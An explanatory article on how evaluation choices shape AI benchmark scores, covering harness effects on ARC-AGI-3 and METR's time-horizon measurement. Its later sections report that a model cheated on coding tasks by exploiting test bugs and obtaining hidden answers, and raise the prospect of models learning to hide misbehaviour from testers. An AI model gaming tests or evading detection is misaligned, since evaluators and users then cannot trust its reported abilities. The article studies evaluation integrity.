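Language models have read a great deal about chess, poker and Werewolf. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize organisation, consists of small turn-based games that they haven't seen, with no instructions. A player has to try actions, work out what they do, guess the goal and then reach it. The score depends on whether the player succeeds and how many actions it takes. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch, and people can solve all of them.

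ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of results from September 2026. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

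| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column. The 62.7% score shows how Astra plays under the same minimal conditions as every other model, including how well it chooses what to write down, while the 99.9% score shows how well it plays with OpenAI's memory software. The software mattered more than extra reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

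Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which had made the comparison itself, later explained that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, still eight times Sol's score.

OpenAI had argued before Astra's release that the Standard harness limited its models' performance. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With retained reasoning and condensed conversations, Sol solved all six levels.

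The fairer score depends on the comparison, as it did with AlphaStar's camera. People remember their own reasoning between moves, so the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions humans played under. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize considers the Standard harness better for comparing models from different companies, and thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses.

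Astra also played in a third setup that let it run its own code. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The human testers didn't have these tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. ARC Prize doesn't claim Astra is an AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most real-world situations.

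### When cheating changes the measurement

A harness affects how well a model can play, but researchers also have to decide which wins to count. In June 2026, that decision changed one estimate of a model's ability more than twentyfold. The nonprofit METR measures models by their 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

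METR gave Sol over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, for example, Sol obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

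| How METR counted cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

An invented example shows how much the counting rule can matter. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If the cheating runs count as failures, its success rate is 30% and its time horizon is probably below 20 hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 20 hours. If they are excluded, the model solves three out of six, so the horizon is about 20 hours.

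None of the three rules measures exactly what the model could do honestly. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that cheated on tasks it could have solved. Counting it as success measures whether the model can get its work accepted, even by cheating. Excluding the runs with cheating works only if the model cheats about equally often on tasks it can and can't solve. Excluding Sol's also left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

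METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The highest, 270 hours, is especially doubtful because it equals nearly seven working weeks, while the tasks take people a day at most. METR thought Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

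A capable model may find a new flaw after researchers have repaired a test, so they need to state with each result what counted as cheating, how they looked for it and how they scored it. METR adds that the tasks and the wording of the prompt can change how often a model cheats, which fits the chess results.

These rules can only deal with cheating that the testers detect. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had reported incidents of its own. It would worry more about a later model that seemed to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.
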